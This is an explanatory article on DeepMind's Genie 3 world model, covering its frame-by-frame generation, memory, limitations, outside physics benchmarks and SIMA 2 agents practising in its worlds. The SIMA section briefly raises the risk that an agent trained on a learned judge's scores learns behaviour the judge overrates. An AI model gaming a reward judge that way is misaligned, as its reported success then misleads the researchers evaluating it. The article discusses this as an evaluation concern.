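# Genie 3: Google DeepMind's real-time interactive world model

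## What is Genie 3, and how does it generate a world in real time?

Genie 3 is an AI model that turns a written description into a scene that a person can move around in. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it on 5 August 2025. The user types a prompt and the model generates a first view. It then generates each new frame in response to the user's key presses, fast enough to feel like a video game. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, can take the user's place. Genie 3 is the third model in a series that began in February 2024. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the fourth on 27 October 2026.

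### World models, game engines and video generators

DeepMind calls Genie 3 a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to what someone does in it. Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter, who lead the Genie work, explained the idea in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. Parker-Holder credited a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term. Fruchter compared world models to language models, which learn a representation of language by learning to predict the next word. A world model learns to predict what comes next in an environment, given a sequence of actions, and Genie 3 produces that prediction as an image.

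Ordinary video games work differently. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a game as a loop of two steps: the program updates the game's state according to the player's input, then draws that state on the screen. In the 1993 shooting game Doom, the state is whatever the program holds in memory, such as the player's health and the position of each monster. Programmers write the rules for both steps by hand.

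A model that simulates a world from pictures has no hand-written rules and no such list of monsters. In the notation of the same paper, it samples each new frame from a learned probability distribution

q(oₙ | o₁ … oₙ₋₁, a₁ … aₙ),

where the o's are frames, the a's are the user's actions, and the bar means "given". Whatever a game engine would look up in memory, the model has to work out from earlier frames or invent.

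The same formula separates a world model from a video generator. A video generator receives its whole instruction at the start, so it can compute all the frames of a clip together. An interactive model has to generate frames in order, because the user presses the key that shapes frame 100 only after seeing frame 99. For this reason, Parker-Holder called Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model" in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, a May 2026 interview with heise online.

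### The announcement of August 2025

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that generates worlds from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second, with consistency for "a few minutes". Consistency here means how well a world keeps its layout, objects and appearance as the user explores it. A later Google DeepMind product page, *Create your own worlds*, lists the speed as 20 to 24 frames per second.

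The announcement also introduced promptable world events, which let a user change a running world by typing text, for example to alter the weather or add an object or a character. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated* describes a press briefing where DeepMind staff had the model add a herd of deer to a ski run while someone was skiing down it. The deer did not move very realistically. DeepMind values the feature mainly for "what if" cases. In *Genie 3*, team members Ball and Spencer (2025) described the events as a way to model counterfactuals by starting from one situation and trying out different developments.

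DeepMind set the model beside three earlier Google systems. GameNGen is the Doom simulator that Valevski and colleagues built. Genie 2 is the direct predecessor, which Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, had presented eight months before. Veo is Google's video generator. According to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), the comparison covered resolution, domain, control, interaction horizon (how long a user can keep interacting) and latency. Papers, announcements and press reports give these values:

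| Model | Resolution | Domain | Control | Length | Real time? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | 320 × 240 | Doom | The game's own keys | Several minutes of play | Yes, 20 frames per second | Valevski and colleagues |
| Genie 2 | 360p | 3D scenes from an image | Keyboard and mouse | Mostly 10–20 seconds, a minute at most | Only in a lower-quality version | Parker-Holder and colleagues; Engadget |
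| Veo 3 | Up to 4K | General video | Instructions for a whole clip | Clips under 10 seconds | Not interactive | PetaPixel |
| Genie 3 | 720p | General, from text | Navigation and typed events | A few minutes | Yes, 24 frames per second | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |

Genie 3 was the first general model to combine all the capabilities in the table, though it does not lead in every one. Veo 3 produces sharper pictures, and GameNGen ran in real time a year earlier, but only for one game.

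### The generation loop

DeepMind describes Genie 3 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces each new frame from earlier frames and actions.

1. The user describes a world and the character to move through it.
2. The model generates the opening view. A summary of the leads' interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which VoiceRank carries, puts the wait at about three seconds.
3. The user presses a key, and the signal travels over the network to a cluster of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.
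4. The model computes the next frame from the description, the earlier frames and actions, and the new key press.
5. The frame travels back to the user's screen and joins the history, and the loop returns to the third step.

At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. It cannot prepare the next second of video in advance because it does not yet have the user's key presses. The GameNGen paper gives an idea of how little time this is. GameNGen is a diffusion model, which starts each frame as random noise and removes the noise in steps. On a single TPU, each step took 10 milliseconds and converting the result into a visible picture took another 10, so a frame with four steps took 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 frames per second. Image generators of this type usually need dozens of steps. Valevski and colleagues suspected that four were enough because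 Doom has a narrow range of images and the preceding frames largely determine the next one. Genie 3's 720p frames have twelve times as many pixels as GameNGen's, and Genie 3 is not confined to one game. DeepMind has not published a similar timing breakdown for Genie 3.

Besides running fast, the model has to keep errors from building up, because its output becomes its input and a small flaw in one frame feeds into the next. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this is why generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating an entire video. The GameNGen team gave their network real game frames as input during training, but during play it received frames it had generated itself. When they tested it with the player standing still, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second. To correct this, they added random noise to the past frames during training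 and gave the network the noise level as an extra input, so that it learned to fix flawed frames.

The remedy kept the simulation looking realistic. Human raters compared three-second clips of the simulation, taken after five to ten minutes of play, with clips of the real game, and picked out the real one 50% of the time, which is chance. The researchers, who knew the simulation's weak points, could often tell within seconds. But when the team fed the same key presses to the simulation and the game, the two often diverged after a few steps, mostly because slight differences in movement speed added up. A generated world can therefore look right for a long time while departing from what the real environment would have done. Fruchter worked on both systems, but DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 3 uses the same remedy.

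Looking back also takes more computation as the history grows. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and the first two Genies, divide each frame into tokens, small units of compressed picture, and relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. Suppose, for illustration, that each frame has 1,000 tokens. One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, or 1.44 million tokens. If every token of a new frame attends to every token of the past minute, each layer of the network makes 1.44 billion comparisons per frame, 24 times a second. With only 16 frames of history, each layer makes 16 million comparisons per frame.

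*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Genie 1, describes a network that needs fewer comparisons because it splits the operation in two. The network first relates each token to the others in its own frame, then to the tokens at the same position in earlier frames. With the illustrative numbers, a full minute of history requires 1,000 × 1,000 plus 1,000 × 1,440 comparisons, or about 2.4 million. Genie 3 also needs some way to reduce the comparisons, but DeepMind has not revealed which method it uses.

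### One minute of memory, several minutes of play

Visual memory is how far back the model can recall what it showed. DeepMind says Genie 3's memory lasts about one minute, while a session can run for several minutes. The two figures are easy to confuse. For example, TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) credited the model with several minutes of memory.

Suppose a user looks at a house with a red door, then turns around and walks down the street. If she looks back after 30 seconds, the door last appeared 720 frames ago. That is within the model's 1,440-frame memory, so it can draw the same red door again. If she looks back only after 80 seconds, the door last appeared 1,920 frames ago and is no longer in memory. The picture stays sharp, but the model has to fill in a house front that fits the description and the rest of the street, so the door may be green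 or missing. If she had also looked back at 50 seconds, the red door would have appeared in more recent frames and would probably still be there at 80 seconds. In DeepMind's own demonstration, which stays within the memory limit, the trees beside an ancient Greek temple leave the view and return unchanged over 40 seconds.

The earlier system GameNGen had access to only 64 past frames, a little over three seconds, yet it ran for many minutes. The player's health and ammunition stayed correct because the numbers were always on the screen. For things out of view, the network generated whatever was likely. If a player kept firing at nothing, an enemy might appear, because in the training recordings shots usually meant that an enemy was there. Doubling the history from 32 to 64 frames barely improved the predictions, and Valevski and colleagues concluded that a longer memory would probably need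 a different architecture or training method. Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched, fared worse. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that when the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model created a brand new world. Genie 3's one-minute memory is a large advance over both systems.

### Consistency without a stored scene

Other techniques keep a scene consistent by storing it as a three-dimensional object. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network trained on photographs of one scene to give the colour and density at every point in that space. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, each with a fixed position. In both cases the computer draws every view from the same stored data, so a red door is still red an hour later.

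Genie 3 has no such store, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency "an emergent capability". They mean that nobody programmed a map or a rule that objects stay where they are, and that the behaviour arose as the network learned to predict frames. The term describes where the consistency comes from, not how reliable it is. DeepMind did deliberately engineer the network's access to the past minute of frames, which it counts among its technical breakthroughs, so only the network's use of those frames is emergent.

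In return, DeepMind argues, its worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" than those with an explicit 3D representation. This is plausible, because a basic NeRF or splat captures a static scene, while a model that generates each frame anew can show rain or a passing crowd. But in a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an interview from the week after the launch, Parker-Holder admitted that more dynamic scenes tended to work less well and that their motion tended to fade.

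### What the earlier models reveal about the design

DeepMind did not disclose Genie 3's size, training data or network design in its announcement. The company disclosed much more about the model's predecessors, which are the best available guide, although Genie 3 may differ from them in any detail.

The internet holds vast amounts of gameplay video, but the recordings do not show which buttons the players pressed. For Genie 1, Bruce and colleagues therefore had a network infer the actions. Its encoder receives the past frames and the next frame, and must summarise the change between them as one of only eight codes. The decoder receives the past frames and the code, and must reconstruct the next frame. Because the decoder has no other information about the next frame, training pushes the encoder to put the most important change into the code, such as the character jumping or moving right.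 After training, the user picks the code instead of the encoder. Nobody labels the eight codes, so a new player has to try them out, but each keeps its meaning from one scene to the next.

The model's other two components are a tokenizer, which compresses video into tokens, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next frame's tokens from the past tokens and the chosen action. Genie 1 has about 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. It could draw on 16 frames and produced about one frame per second, which is too slow for real-time play.

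Genie 2 moved to three-dimensional worlds and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It started from an image, which another model could generate from text. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe it as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. "Latent" means that it works on compressed frames. An autoencoder compresses each frame, a large transformer predicts the next compressed frame, and a decoder turns that frame back into pixels. A causal mask, as in language models, prevents the transformer from using later frames to predict earlier ones. To make the controls more effective, the team used classifier-free guidance, which compares the predictions with and without the user's action and exaggerates the difference. The full model was too slow for live play, but a distilled version, a faster network trained to imitate the full model, ran in real time with lower image quality.

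GameNGen came from a separate line of research. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces that line back to GameGAN, which imitated Pac-Man and Doom but was unstable to train, and to DIAMOND, which applied diffusion to Atari games. Researchers from both lines worked on Genie 3. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that Genie 2's worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds, and that his group then joined forces with Fruchter, who had co-led the video model Veo 2 and helped to create GameNGen. Genie 3 may well combine elements of Genie 2, Veo 2 and GameNGen, but this is an inference from who built it.

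### The limitations DeepMind listed

Parker-Holder and Fruchter named five limitations at the launch, and DeepMind's later product page repeats them all.

- **Actions.** An agent inside the world can do little beyond moving about. Typed events can change much more, but the agent does not necessarily carry them out itself.
- **Several agents.** Accurate modelling of complex interactions between independent agents in one world remains a research problem.
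- **Real places.** The model cannot reproduce actual locations with perfect geographic accuracy.
- **Text.** Signs and other writing are often legible only if the prompt supplied the words.
- **Duration.** Interaction lasts a few minutes, not hours.

The list omits faulty physics, although the deer on the ski slope was already a sign of it and independent testers later examined it. Duration may be the most serious of the five limitations for DeepMind's main purpose, training AI agents. Engadget reported from the briefing that the company thinks a simulation must last for hours to be truly useful.

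## How faithful are the worlds it generates?

Two groups of outside researchers tested the physics and consistency of Genie 3's worlds in 2026. One group compared Genie 3 with eleven rival models on walks of up to a minute through their generated worlds. Genie 3 did well, particularly at keeping places the same when revisited and preventing movement through walls. The other group set a harder standard by performing the same actions in Genie 3 and in a physics simulator. Genie 3's worlds looked convincing, but actions often had the wrong consequences.

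### The same actions in a simulator

*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares world models with nine scenes built in Unity, an engine for 3D games and simulations. Unity calculates the motion of every object, so it supplies exact positions, speeds and collisions. For each test, the researchers gave a world model the opening frame and a description of the scene, then performed matching actions in Unity and in the model. Because a world model produces only pictures, they used image-analysis software to estimate positions and speeds from its frames. In most tests, each model had five attempts.

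Hu and colleagues' paper calls the Google system Project Genie, after the web app for making and exploring generated worlds, which has run on two different models. The tested app ran on Genie 3, because the results were released in October 2026, before Project Genie received Genie 4. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only selected testers had Genie 4 at the end of that month, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its arrival in Project Genie on 18 November.

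Seven of the paper's sixteen authors work at Unity, a company with some interest in showing that generated worlds are less accurate than conventional simulations. Unity's simulation is also an imperfect standard of correctness. In a scene with a half-filled bottle, for instance, Unity moves the liquid by a simplified formula, so a model could depart from it and still be realistic. The standard is much less open to dispute for rolling balls and falling dominoes.

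### Dominoes

In the domino scene, the player pushes a heavy ball across the floor into one leg of a platform. The platform tips over, releases a second ball resting on top, and sets off a row of dominoes. Hu and colleagues divided the sequence into four stages: rolling, impact, topple and cascade. Small changes to the first ball's starting state produce two other outcomes. In a glancing run, the ball clips a leg, the platform stays up, and the ball knocks over the dominoes itself. In a direct strike, the ball misses the platform and hits the dominoes first.

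The team recorded five Project Genie runs of each kind. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened and why, using eight frames for each question. For example, the correct answer to why the platform began to move was that the rolling ball had knocked away its support. A run counted as keeping the full causal chain if GPT-5.4 answered correctly for every stage in sequence.

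Project Genie kept the full chain in 3 of 15 runs. Unity's videos passed in 13 of 15, and since Unity's physics is correct by definition here, its two failures are judging errors. On individual questions about causes, however, GPT-5.4 answered 90% correctly for Project Genie and 100% for Unity. A single moment in a generated video, such as a ball hitting a leg, usually makes sense, but the model carries its effect through to the last domino much less often.

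All three of Project Genie's successes came from the standard sequence, where Unity passed five times out of five. The direct strikes give the strongest evidence of failure, since Unity passed five times and Project Genie never passed. The glancing runs are weaker evidence. Unity passed only three of them because GPT-5.4 had difficulty detecting that the ball clipped the leg, and GPT-5.4 answered as many individual questions correctly for Project Genie as for Unity.

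Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the overall gap, because GPT-5.4 matched the answer key on 88.4% of questions, close to the 89.5% for human reviewers. Two decisions by the researchers also helped Project Genie. They showed GPT-5.4 the entire generated clip for each question, so an event at the wrong time could still count, and they left out runs that began too far from the intended scene.

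It is hard to tell how many of the failures came from bad physics and how many from differences in the setup. A person steered Project Genie by hand, so the timing of the pushes did not match Unity's exactly, and the app often failed to reproduce the opening scene faithfully. In this scene, a slightly misplaced ball can change everything that follows. With only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is also wide, from about 4% to 48%, though even the upper end is far below Unity's 87%.

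### Steering, speed and shadows

Hu and colleagues tested steering by measuring optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture between frames. They compared its average direction with the direction the command should produce. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Project Genie scored 0.99 in the domino scene and 0.98 in a scene with a chrome ball among yellow ones. In BallRoller, where a white ball rolls among obstacles and 15 coloured balls, it scored −0.33, so the picture moved more against the command than with it. LingBot-World, an open model from the Chinese company Ant Group, scored 1.00 in the same scene. One possible cause is that none of these models lets a user choose which object a key controls, so a key press may move the camera or the whole scene instead of the ball.

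Good steering did not guarantee that the scene then moved correctly. In the chrome-ball scene, Project Genie's movement differed from Unity's by about 77% of the size of Unity's movement, compared with 49% for LingBot-World.

On a highway, Project Genie turned the car as commanded, but the car finished 9.39 metres from the correct spot. Some of this error comes from the measuring method, since Unity's own video, scored the same way, had an error of 1.73 metres. Matrix-Game 2.0, an open model from Skywork, did far worse: the car stayed parked while the camera moved past it.

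The researchers also compared momentum (mass times velocity) and kinetic energy (the energy of motion). Project Genie's average error was 25.7% of the peak value for the car and 26.8% for a billiard ball, versus about 5% for Unity's own videos. The team took each object's mass from Unity, so these errors come from wrong velocities. The errors are about as large for a car on an open road as for colliding balls, so collisions cannot be the only cause.

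Shadows can be checked for consistency without matching actions. Under one sun, the shadows of a table and a chair should imply the same light direction. Hu and colleagues inferred a direction from each object's shadow and measured the spread. Project Genie's standard deviation was about 66 degrees, which was typical, as the other five models ranged from 59 to 98 degrees. A viewer could easily miss the mistake, because Project Genie's shadows otherwise looked stable from frame to frame and the table stayed in view 96% of the time. The measure is rough, because any object that a model invents adds to the spread.

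The last group of tests measured whether a scene's main object, such as the white ball in the billiard scene, stayed consistent as the camera turned. A recognition network compared the object in each frame with the object in the first, and the score is the share of frames that matched. A frame also fails if the software cannot find the object, so the score combines objects that change with objects that vanish. In the billiard scene, Project Genie scored 76% with small camera movements and 30% over a full turn. In the chrome-ball scene, its score fell much less, from 99.9% to 85%, and it was the best of four models. Each setting had five runs with large variation between them, so the billiard result is better evidence that consistency can fail than of how often it does.

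Some of the highest error figures are weak evidence that Project Genie is inaccurate. In a garden scene, its errors in the depth of objects reached 170%, but scoring Unity's video against itself produced errors of up to 222%.

### Walks of up to a minute

The simulator tests are deliberately short. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, tested whether a world holds up over 10 to 60 seconds of continuous movement. Their benchmark first appeared in June as *WorldOdysseyBench* (2026), and they later revised it. It has 1,006 test cases, each with an opening picture and a sequence of key presses. Twelve models took the tests in first person, where the user sees through the character's eyes. The scores run from 0 to 100:

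| Score | How the researchers measured it | Genie 3 | Rank of 12 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action following | Reconstructed the camera's path from the video and compared it with the keys | 76.3 | 8th | Matrix-Game 3.0, 91.3 |
| Visual quality | Had neural networks rate the frames, and subtracted for decline during the run | 66.2 | 9th | SANA-WM-AR, 74.4 |
| Physics | Checked collisions, falls, reflections, shadows and rigid shapes | 66.7 | 1st | Happy Oyster, 61.4 |
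| Memory | Sent the camera out and back, and compared 3D reconstructions of the two halves | 72.1 | 1st | Lyra 2.0, 66.5 |
| Overall | Averaged the four scores | 70.3 | 1st | Lyra 2.0, 69.6 |

Genie 3 scores less than a point higher overall than Lyra 2.0, an open model from Nvidia, but Lyra 2.0 follows key presses much better. Genie 3's movement matched the exact command in only 62% of frames, although the shape of its path scored 89. Late responses and overcorrections can cancel out over a whole path, so a model may end up heading the right way despite missing many individual key presses.

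Genie 3's largest advantage is in mechanics, the part of the physics score that covers collisions, passing through objects, deformation and gravity. It scored 61.5, compared with 45.5 for Happy Oyster, a closed model from Alibaba, and less than 8 for each of the ten open models. This is consistent with the simulator results because the two tests use different standards. A camera that stops at a wall can pass Xu and colleagues' test even if its speed is wrong, while the Unity comparison penalises every departure from the correct speed.

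Genie 3's memory score fell as runs got longer, from 80 on runs of up to 15 seconds to 72 on runs of 15 to 30 seconds and 62 on runs of 30 to 60 seconds. It still ranked first at all three lengths, and the average of the twelve models fell further, from 65 to 41. Steering errors also have more time to accumulate in longer runs, and the researchers could reduce their effect on the memory score but not eliminate it. All the physics runs lasted a minute, so nobody can tell from them whether physics also gets worse with time.

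In third person, where the user sees the character from outside, Happy Oyster came first of five with 70.7 and Genie 3 second with 61.9. The order depends on one scoring rule. Xu and colleagues multiplied each model's average by the share of runs in which the character stayed trackable throughout, which was 96% for Happy Oyster and 84% for Genie 3. Without that step, Genie 3 would lead by 73.8 to 73.3. The rule is reasonable, since a game is hardly playable if the character disappears, but several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster. The tests also rely on automated judges and estimated camera paths, and the team could not run the closed models under the same conditions as the open ones.

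### Other rankings

Other benchmarks confirm Genie 3's strength in memory more than its first place overall. *ABot-World-0* (2026), a July paper about a competing model, reports seven scores from the same benchmark, and Happy Oyster beats Genie 3 on five of them, including memory. These scores probably come from before the revision, which would mean the ranking of the two closed models changed with the scoring method.

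Genie 3 ranks 12th on the leaderboard for *WBench* (2026), with an average of 74.1. Physics is the lowest of its five scores, at 65.7. Meituan, the Chinese technology company that publishes the leaderboard, has its own video model, LongCat-Video, in 13th place. The ranking includes general video generators. The clips last only about 5 to 10 seconds, according to Xu and colleagues, so a model gets little benefit from a minute of memory.

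*SceneMemBench* (2026) tests what happens when a model returns to a scene. Genie 3 preserved both appearance and geometry better than the other models tested, by margins unlikely to be due to random variation between cases. However, its results varied with the route. Its geometry score was 0.30 out of 1 on one type of revisit, which involved moving forward and looking back, and 0.74 on another, which introduced a new viewpoint.

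### Looking right and behaving right

These results largely support DeepMind's claims about consistency. Genie 3 remembers places better than its rivals do. DeepMind describes a visual memory of about a minute, but the memory scores fall well within that time, so the minute is better understood as the end of a gradual decline than as a period of perfect recall.

The claims about physics hold up less well. DeepMind's launch post listed modelling physical properties, including water and lighting, among Genie 3's capabilities. Genie 3 can produce water and light that look convincing, but to be physically accurate, the world must also change after a given action as the real one would.

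A model that has learned to predict likely pictures can produce a plausible scene that contradicts its prompt. In the highway scene, the prompt said that the road began abruptly, with only open sky behind it. When the camera turned around, Project Genie showed an ordinary highway continuing into the distance. All 40 runs by Project Genie and three other models failed on this point.

Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that Genie 3 passed through walls less often when the first-person view included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon, than when it showed no body or object. A real wall would be equally solid in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model relies partly on visual associations from its training data. Perhaps the data include many videos in which a person holding something stops at a wall, and many others in which a free camera passes through.

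Visual similarity scores can hide such errors. Hu and colleagues scored the bottle scene with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, so lower is better. Tencent's HY-WorldPlay scored 0.30 and Project Genie 0.62. HY-WorldPlay drew the bottle at about half the correct size, which left more room for a well-matched background, but the tilt of its liquid was no more accurate than Project Genie's.

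How faithful a world needs to be depends on its use. For a concept sketch, a virtual stroll or a casual game, a believable picture and a stable layout may be enough. A player will notice missed key presses, but probably not that a car stopped nine metres too far along an empty road. An agent learning to find its way around a building needs reliable steering and a stable layout, but can tolerate wrong shadows.

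Physical accuracy is essential when someone wants to learn from a simulation's outcome. A difference of nine metres can decide whether a car stops before a crossing or on it. The "what if" questions that DeepMind wants to explore with typed events also require accuracy, because a wrong consequence gives a wrong answer. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues write that existing world models struggle to capture physical interactions accurately over long periods, which limits their use in training and testing robots. Researchers can test a world model more directly with *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, by measuring how much of an agent's real performance remains when it sees only the model's predictions. Neither of the two main benchmark teams ran such a test on Genie 3.

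## Can AI agents learn in generated worlds, and does that lead towards AGI?

DeepMind went further than the benchmark teams by having its own agents practise in Genie 3's worlds. It had wanted such worlds before it could generate them. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that in 2022 his group was training agents in simulated environments, but that the environments were not rich or varied enough to produce the generality that AGI requires. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

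### The argument from experience

In the launch announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents can train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act competently in unfamiliar situations, an agent needs experience of acting in many different ones.
2. Hand-built environments are too few and too uniform to provide that experience, and robots cannot collect enough of it in the real world.
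3. A world model can generate a new environment from a sentence, so the supply has no fixed limit.
4. World models therefore remove an obstacle on the way to AGI.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the announcement: that what an agent learns in a generated world carries over to the real one, and that skill at acting in a physical environment is part of what AI still lacks.

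DeepMind's own results support the first premise. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports tests of ordinary Gemini models, Google's general-purpose AI models, on tasks in ten games and research environments. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger, Pro, in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Training on text, images and video had not taught the models to act reliably in these environments.

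DeepMind also hopes that agents will discover things people would not have shown them. According to TechTalks, Parker-Holder spoke of a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents, which perceive and act through a body or an avatar. Move 37 was an unexpected move that DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in a game of Go.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), also at DeepMind, proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result is easy to confuse with the claim that learning in generated worlds leads towards AGI, but it is about a model inside the agent, whereas Genie 3 is a simulator outside it.

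The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. Someone asks the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose its goal, either opening the door at most 60 times or opening it more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the threshold and noting where the robot's choice switches, the questioner can estimate the probability from the robot's behaviour alone.

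For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the greatest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value for n = 101 and within 0.05 for n = 401. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is competent only at goals it can reach with its next action, its behaviour need not reveal any model.

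The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, and that the agent observes all of it and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to randomness.

None of this shows that an agent should train in generated worlds, because an agent that learned everything from a physical robot would also have to contain a model. If anything, the theorem makes the question of transfer more pressing, since an agent that masters Genie 3's worlds would have to learn how those worlds behave, including where they behave wrongly.

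### SIMA in worlds it had never seen

SIMA is DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds. It takes the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language as input, and operates the controls as a person would. For the August 2025 launch, Parker-Holder and Fruchter's team generated several worlds and gave a recent version of SIMA a set of goals in each. SIMA sent navigation commands to Genie 3, which generated the results without access to the goal. With access, Genie 3 could have simply placed the target in SIMA's path. The team presented the runs as a test of the two systems' compatibility, and SIMA did not learn from them.

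SIMA 2 followed later that year. The SIMA Team built it by training Gemini Flash-Lite on recordings of people playing games and on examples of dialogue and reasoning that another Gemini model had written. The agent then practised tasks whose outcome a program could check. All this training took place in seven commercial games and three research environments, where SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human players.

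SIMA 2 also coped with unfamiliar games. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA managed only two kinds of task. Genie 3's photorealistic scenes differed more from its training, since SIMA 2 had learned to act only in games and research environments. It could navigate to particular points of interest in various natural and urban scenes. The researchers assessed these runs qualitatively, without a success rate, so the result shows that SIMA 2 can do such tasks but not how often it succeeds.

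### Practice without human demonstrations

The same paper reports the most direct evidence for the "unlimited curriculum", an experiment in which SIMA 2 trained on its own attempts in Genie 3:

1. The team divided its Genie 3 scenes into urban ones for practice and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store.
2. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks.
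3. A Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score reflected whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions.
4. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts.

The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The improved agent also beat the original on most tasks in the natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised there. The SIMA Team called the experiment a "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model, but Genie 3's limited actions don't justify calling it universal.

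SIMA 2 could not have improved on the natural scenes by memorising the streets and shops where it practised. But Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes. If Genie 3 has a quirk in how it responds to a turn or draws a distant object, SIMA 2 could have learned that quirk in the city and used it again in the forest. The experiment shows transfer between two kinds of generated scene, but it does not show transfer to the real world.

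The scoring is a second source of uncertainty, because an agent that trains on a learned judge's scores may also learn behaviour that the judge overrates. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. In a conventional simulator, researchers can check the judge by looking up the agent's position. Genie 3 doesn't store positions, so someone has to decide from the picture whether the agent reached the mushroom. The SIMA Team had five people rate each video for some of its game tasks, but reported no human ratings for the practice in Genie 3.

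A parallel experiment in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was also new to SIMA 2, makes it less likely that the gains were merely a scoring artefact. The agent initially passed the success threshold on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually passed it on all of them. In a fuller version, a Gemini model also invented the tasks. When a person then instructed the improved agent to progress through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a shelter has been built, so this progress did not depend on Gemini's scoring. The method can therefore teach real skills, at least in an environment with reliable rules.

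### Would the skills carry over to a robot?

DeepMind has not shown that practice in Genie 3 improves a physical robot. The SIMA Team presents robotics as an eventual application and suggests an agent might one day control a robot through a keyboard and mouse. Navigation is also a favourable test for Genie 3, which is better at remembering places and stopping movement at walls than at simulating the effects of a collision. Picking up a cup or opening a stiff drawer depends on physical details that Genie 3 often gets wrong.

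Other researchers have shown that practice in generated environments can help robots. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) describes a system that generates 3D worlds for a physics simulator, with objects that have definite sizes and physical properties. After agents practised there by trial and error, their success rate rose from 9.7% to 79.8% in simulation, and from 21.7% to 75.0% on real robots. This supports DeepMind's idea that machines can produce useful training environments, but also a rival way of building them, because these 3D worlds have an explicit structure that Genie 3's worlds lack. *World-Gymnast* (2026) comes closer to DeepMind's approach by training robot controllers inside a learned world model, on tasks such as moving a pot onto a drying rack.

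The premise that hand-built environments are too scarce also needs qualifying, because SIMA 2 gained most of its ability from human players and ten hand-built environments. It was already competent when practice in Genie 3 improved it further. The experiment did not compare this practice with the same amount of extra practice in ordinary games, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the generated worlds rather than from additional training.

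Genie 3 can generate an unlimited number of scenes, but an agent can learn about the real world from them only what the model reproduces correctly. If drawers open wrongly in every generated kitchen, the agent will learn that mistake however many kitchens it trains in.

### What a failure in simulation reveals

Errors in the simulation matter for testing agents as well as for training them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggested using Genie 3 to find agents' weaknesses. According to TechTalks, the lead researchers accept that success in such a simulation cannot guarantee success in reality, but argue that failure can show that an agent is unreliable.

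Success in a generated world doesn't prove that an agent is reliable, because it might have succeeded only because a generated wall let it through, and no set of tests covers every situation it will meet. Failure shows a fault in the agent only if the simulation was accurate in the respect that caused the failure. Suppose a driving agent brakes in time for a pedestrian, but the generated car slides on for another nine metres and hits them. That collision reveals a fault in the world model. If the agent never brakes although the pedestrian is plainly visible, the fault is probably the agent's, because the error came before the simulator had to calculate the car's stopping distance.

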